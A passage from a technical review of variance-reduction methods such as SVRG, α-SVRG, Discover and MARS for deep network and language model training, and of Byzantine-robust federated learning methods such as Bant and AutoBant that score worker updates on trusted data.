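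Yin and colleagues computed the average of α* over coordinates while training small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. The average stayed near 1 for logistic regression, but fell to about 0.6 with two layers and 0.4 with four. It returned to 1 at each new reference point, and in the deeper networks its average per epoch declined as training went on. The ratio σ_X/σ_Y stayed close to 1 throughout, so the decline came from a weakening correlation between the network's gradients and those at the last reference point. The coefficient was also lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

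If σ_X and σ_Y are equal, the variance relative to SGD depends only on r:

| Correlation r | Standard SVRG, 2(1 − r) | Best coefficient, 1 − r² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |

The best coefficient prevents SVRG from adding noise, but it barely lowers the correlation needed for SVRG to be worth its computation. A variance ratio below 1/3 requires a correlation above 0.83 for standard SVRG and above 0.82 with the best coefficient.

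Computing α* at every step would take as much work as full gradient descent. The α-SVRG method instead starts α between 0.5 and 1 and lowers it linearly to zero by the end of training. The next table shows its ImageNet results with AdamW, a widely used optimiser that scales the step separately for each parameter. The first four models have 5 to 19 million parameters, and the last two have 86 and 89 million.

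| Model | Loss change, standard SVRG | Loss change, α-SVRG | Accuracy, AdamW | Accuracy, α-SVRG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-F | +0.018 | −0.020 | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| ViT-T | −0.012 | −0.028 | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| Swin-F | −0.038 | −0.035 | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| Mixer-S | +0.023 | −0.052 | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| ViT-B | +0.492 | −0.011 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | +0.469 | −0.002 | 83.7% | 83.1% |

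The training losses with AdamW were between 2.6 and 3.5, so the improvements were small, and they nearly vanished for the two largest models. α-SVRG did better on small datasets. On a set of pet photographs, it raised accuracy from 72.8% to 77.8%, while standard SVRG reduced it to 17.6%.

These comparisons run each method for the same number of epochs, although α-SVRG needs more computation per epoch. Yin and colleagues estimate that it needs about twice as much as the baseline, and counting the full pass in each epoch brings it to three gradients per step. Using α-SVRG for only the first tenth of training avoids most of the extra computation, but on the pet photographs it kept less than half of the gain in accuracy. With small batches, α-SVRG did worse than AdamW alone.

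The variance reduction also comes too early for robust training. On ConvNeXt-F, α-SVRG had less noise than AdamW for the first ten epochs and about the same afterwards. Error floors depend on the noise late in training, when α is close to zero and the workers send almost plain stochastic gradients.

### One stored gradient per cluster

Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021), in *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, shrink SAGA's table instead. Their method, Discover, groups the samples into clusters, such as the classes of an image dataset, and keeps a running average g_c of the gradients from each cluster c. A sample j from cluster c then contributes

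∇f_j(x) − g_c + ḡ,

where ḡ is the average of the g_c, weighted by how often each cluster occurs. With classes as clusters, CIFAR-10 needs ten stored vectors instead of 50,000. The correction can remove the differences between the clusters' mean gradients but not the variation within a cluster. For strongly convex losses, the guaranteed error floor is accordingly proportional to the step size times the within-cluster variance.

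Discover's accuracy depends on the choice of clusters. On CIFAR-10, it reached 94.2% with classes as clusters and 91.1% with random clusters, compared with 95.3% for SGD with momentum. On ImageNet, with three augmentation methods as clusters, Discover learned faster than momentum at first but performed about the same by the end. It did best when 80% of the training labels were wrong, clearly beating the methods with a single stored average on both datasets. Its steps were slower, at 6.3 per second on CIFAR-10 compared with 10.4 for momentum.

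Tondji and colleagues describe momentum as the special case in which all clusters share one average. With a single average, however, their update rule subtracts and adds back the same value, which leaves plain SGD.

For robust training, clustering by class could remove some of the disagreement that caused the medians to fail on the unbalanced MNIST task, where models trained with them learned only the two most common classes.

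### Language models

Language models avoid some of these obstacles. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, point out that their training now rarely uses data augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout. They compare gradients at consecutive iterates, as STORM does, so the reference point is never more than one step old. Let g_t be the gradient of the current batch at x_t and g′ the gradient of the same batch at x_{t−1}. Leaving aside a step that limits the length of each gradient estimate, the momentum vector is

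m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t + sβ(g_t − g′),

where s sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary momentum has s = 0 and STORM has s = 1. In their tests on GPT-2, an older language model, with 770 million parameters, AdamW needed 50 billion tokens to reach a validation loss of 2.58. MARS needed 28 billion and finished at 2.51.

These gains are weak evidence for variance reduction. To avoid computing a second gradient, most of the runs replaced g′ with g_{t−1}, the gradient already computed on the previous batch. The noise of two different batches does not cancel. At s = 1, the update then becomes

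m_t − g_t = β(m_{t−1} − g_{t−1}),

so m_t approaches the latest stochastic gradient and averages nothing. If the batches' noise is independent, any s between 0 and 1 gives a noisier vector than ordinary momentum. For β = 0.9, its variance is 5% of a single gradient's at s = 0, 7% at s = 0.1 and 31% at s = 0.5. The benefit probably comes from less lag, since the extra term moves the average towards the current gradient. Yuan and colleagues also found that the exact version was only marginally better than the approximate one.

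Later work does not settle the matter. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers only the approximate form. *MARS-M* (2025) combines the same kind of correction with the Muon optimiser and reports steady but modest gains.

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*. They added SVRG corrections to IVON, an optimiser similar to Adam that adds random noise to the parameters, and trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on about 50 billion tokens. They computed the reference gradient on a batch ten times the usual size, rather than on the full dataset, and refreshed it every ten steps. They started the corrections halfway through training.

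The final perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token (lower is better), was 17.4 with the corrections, 18.0 with IVON alone and 18.4 with AdamW. But the corrected method computed three gradients for every one that IVON computed, and tripling the batch size gave similar results. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the corrections gave clear gains per step but none per sample processed. On logistic regression, by contrast, IVON matched the accuracy of the true minimum with the corrections but not without them.

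SVRG matches SGD with a tripled batch, which implies that its gradient variance is about 1/3 of SGD's, the break-even ratio. This inference is indirect because Daheim and colleagues report perplexity, not gradient variance. No published study appears to have measured this ratio on a language model.

SVRG has also done poorly in fine-tuning without backpropagation, where the optimiser estimates gradients from loss values alone. *ConMeZO* (2025) compared its proposed method with an SVRG method on RoBERTa-Large, an older language model. The SVRG method took about 16 minutes per 100 steps, while the proposed method took about one minute. The SVRG method was also slightly less accurate on a sentiment task (92% against 93.5%), despite running for more than twice as many steps.

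### Memory and data seen only once

SAGA's gradient table takes 19 gigabytes for the small MNIST network described earlier and would take about 3 petabytes for the largest GPT-2 model above with a million samples.

In much large-scale pretraining, a model sees each piece of text only once. SVRG does not store a gradient for each sample, but in this setting one full gradient takes as many gradient computations as the entire training run. More storage would not help SAGA, because it would never draw the same sample twice and so never use a stored gradient. The linear convergence rates proved for finite sums do not apply here.

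Large batches and worker momentum are therefore the practical substitutes. For the same computation as SVRG, tripling the batch and using momentum with a weight of 0.1 on the newest gradient reduces the variance of each message 57-fold, if the iterate barely moves. Momentum does not provide linear convergence, but this matters little here because SVRG has not achieved it on deep networks either.

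### Testing updates on trusted data

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) criticises variance-reduced Byzantine-robust methods for modest convergence in deep learning and a tendency to overfit. It cites Defazio and Bottou, whose paper supports the first criticism much better than the second. *Bant* also objects that these methods need an honest majority and that Gorbunov and colleagues did not report test accuracy.

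Their alternative relies on a small trusted dataset that the server keeps. Let f̂ be the average loss on it. When worker i sends a gradient g_i, the server computes how much a step along it would lower this loss:

θ_i = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γg_i).

In each round of the basic method, Bant, the server ignores workers whose θ_i is zero or less. It weights the others by a running average of their share of the total improvement, so one unlucky batch does not remove all of an honest worker's influence. With ten workers and 500 trusted images, this takes 5,500 loss evaluations per round. The validator in the Covenant-72B run scored participants in a similar way.

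A second method, AutoBant, chooses the weights w_i, which are nonnegative and sum to one, to minimise

f̂(x − γ Σ_i w_i g_i).

Its guarantee rests on a simple argument. Equal weights on the honest workers and zero on the others are one of the available choices, so the best choice lowers the trusted loss at least as much as averaging the honest gradients would. Attackers can therefore do no damage as measured by f̂, even if they are in the majority. For K rounds, at least h honest workers in each, N trusted samples and a starting gap Δ between f̂ and its minimum, the average squared gradient norm is at most

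4Δ/(γK) + 6Lγσ²/h + 3ζ² + 2E_N,

where ζ² here bounds each honest worker's deviation separately, and E_N is the error from using a small trusted set, of order 1/N up to logarithms. A smaller step size removes the sampling noise without any variance reduction. However, the terms with ζ² and E_N remain even if nobody attacks, whereas a robust aggregator's error vanishes with the share of attackers.

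Zeno, an earlier method, also scored updates on trusted data. According to Molodtsov and colleagues, its convergence proof contains an error. Zeno draws new trusted samples in each round and uses them to choose the next iterate, so the loss on those samples is a biased estimate of the true loss at that iterate. Molodtsov and colleagues avoid this error by keeping the trusted set fixed, which is why E_N appears in their bound.

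The methods were tested on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a public dataset as the trusted set. The table shows results for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The score is the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | No attack | Random gradients, 60% malicious | Baruch attack, 40% malicious |
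| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam without a defence | 0.956 | 0.348 | 0.125 |
| Centred clipping with nearest-neighbour averaging | 0.954 | 0.562 | 0.876 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 0.010 | 0.176 | 0.012 |
| Bant | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| AutoBant | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

Byz-VR-MARINA failed even without attackers, so its row is weak evidence about robustness. Its F1 score of 0.12 in that test is consistent with a model that flags almost every recording as abnormal. The cause could be poor tuning, or the weakness of variance reduction in deep networks that Defazio and Bottou found. The middle column is also an unfair comparison, because no rule that relies on an honest majority can work with 60% attackers. The last column is the fairest comparison, and there Bant's lead over clipping is much smaller.

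A trusted dataset lets the server judge updates only on the kinds of data it contains. An honest hospital whose patients differ from those in the dataset may send updates that raise the loss on that dataset, and the server would then ignore them. An attacker can send an update that lowers this loss but also plants a fault that appears only on inputs the dataset does not contain.
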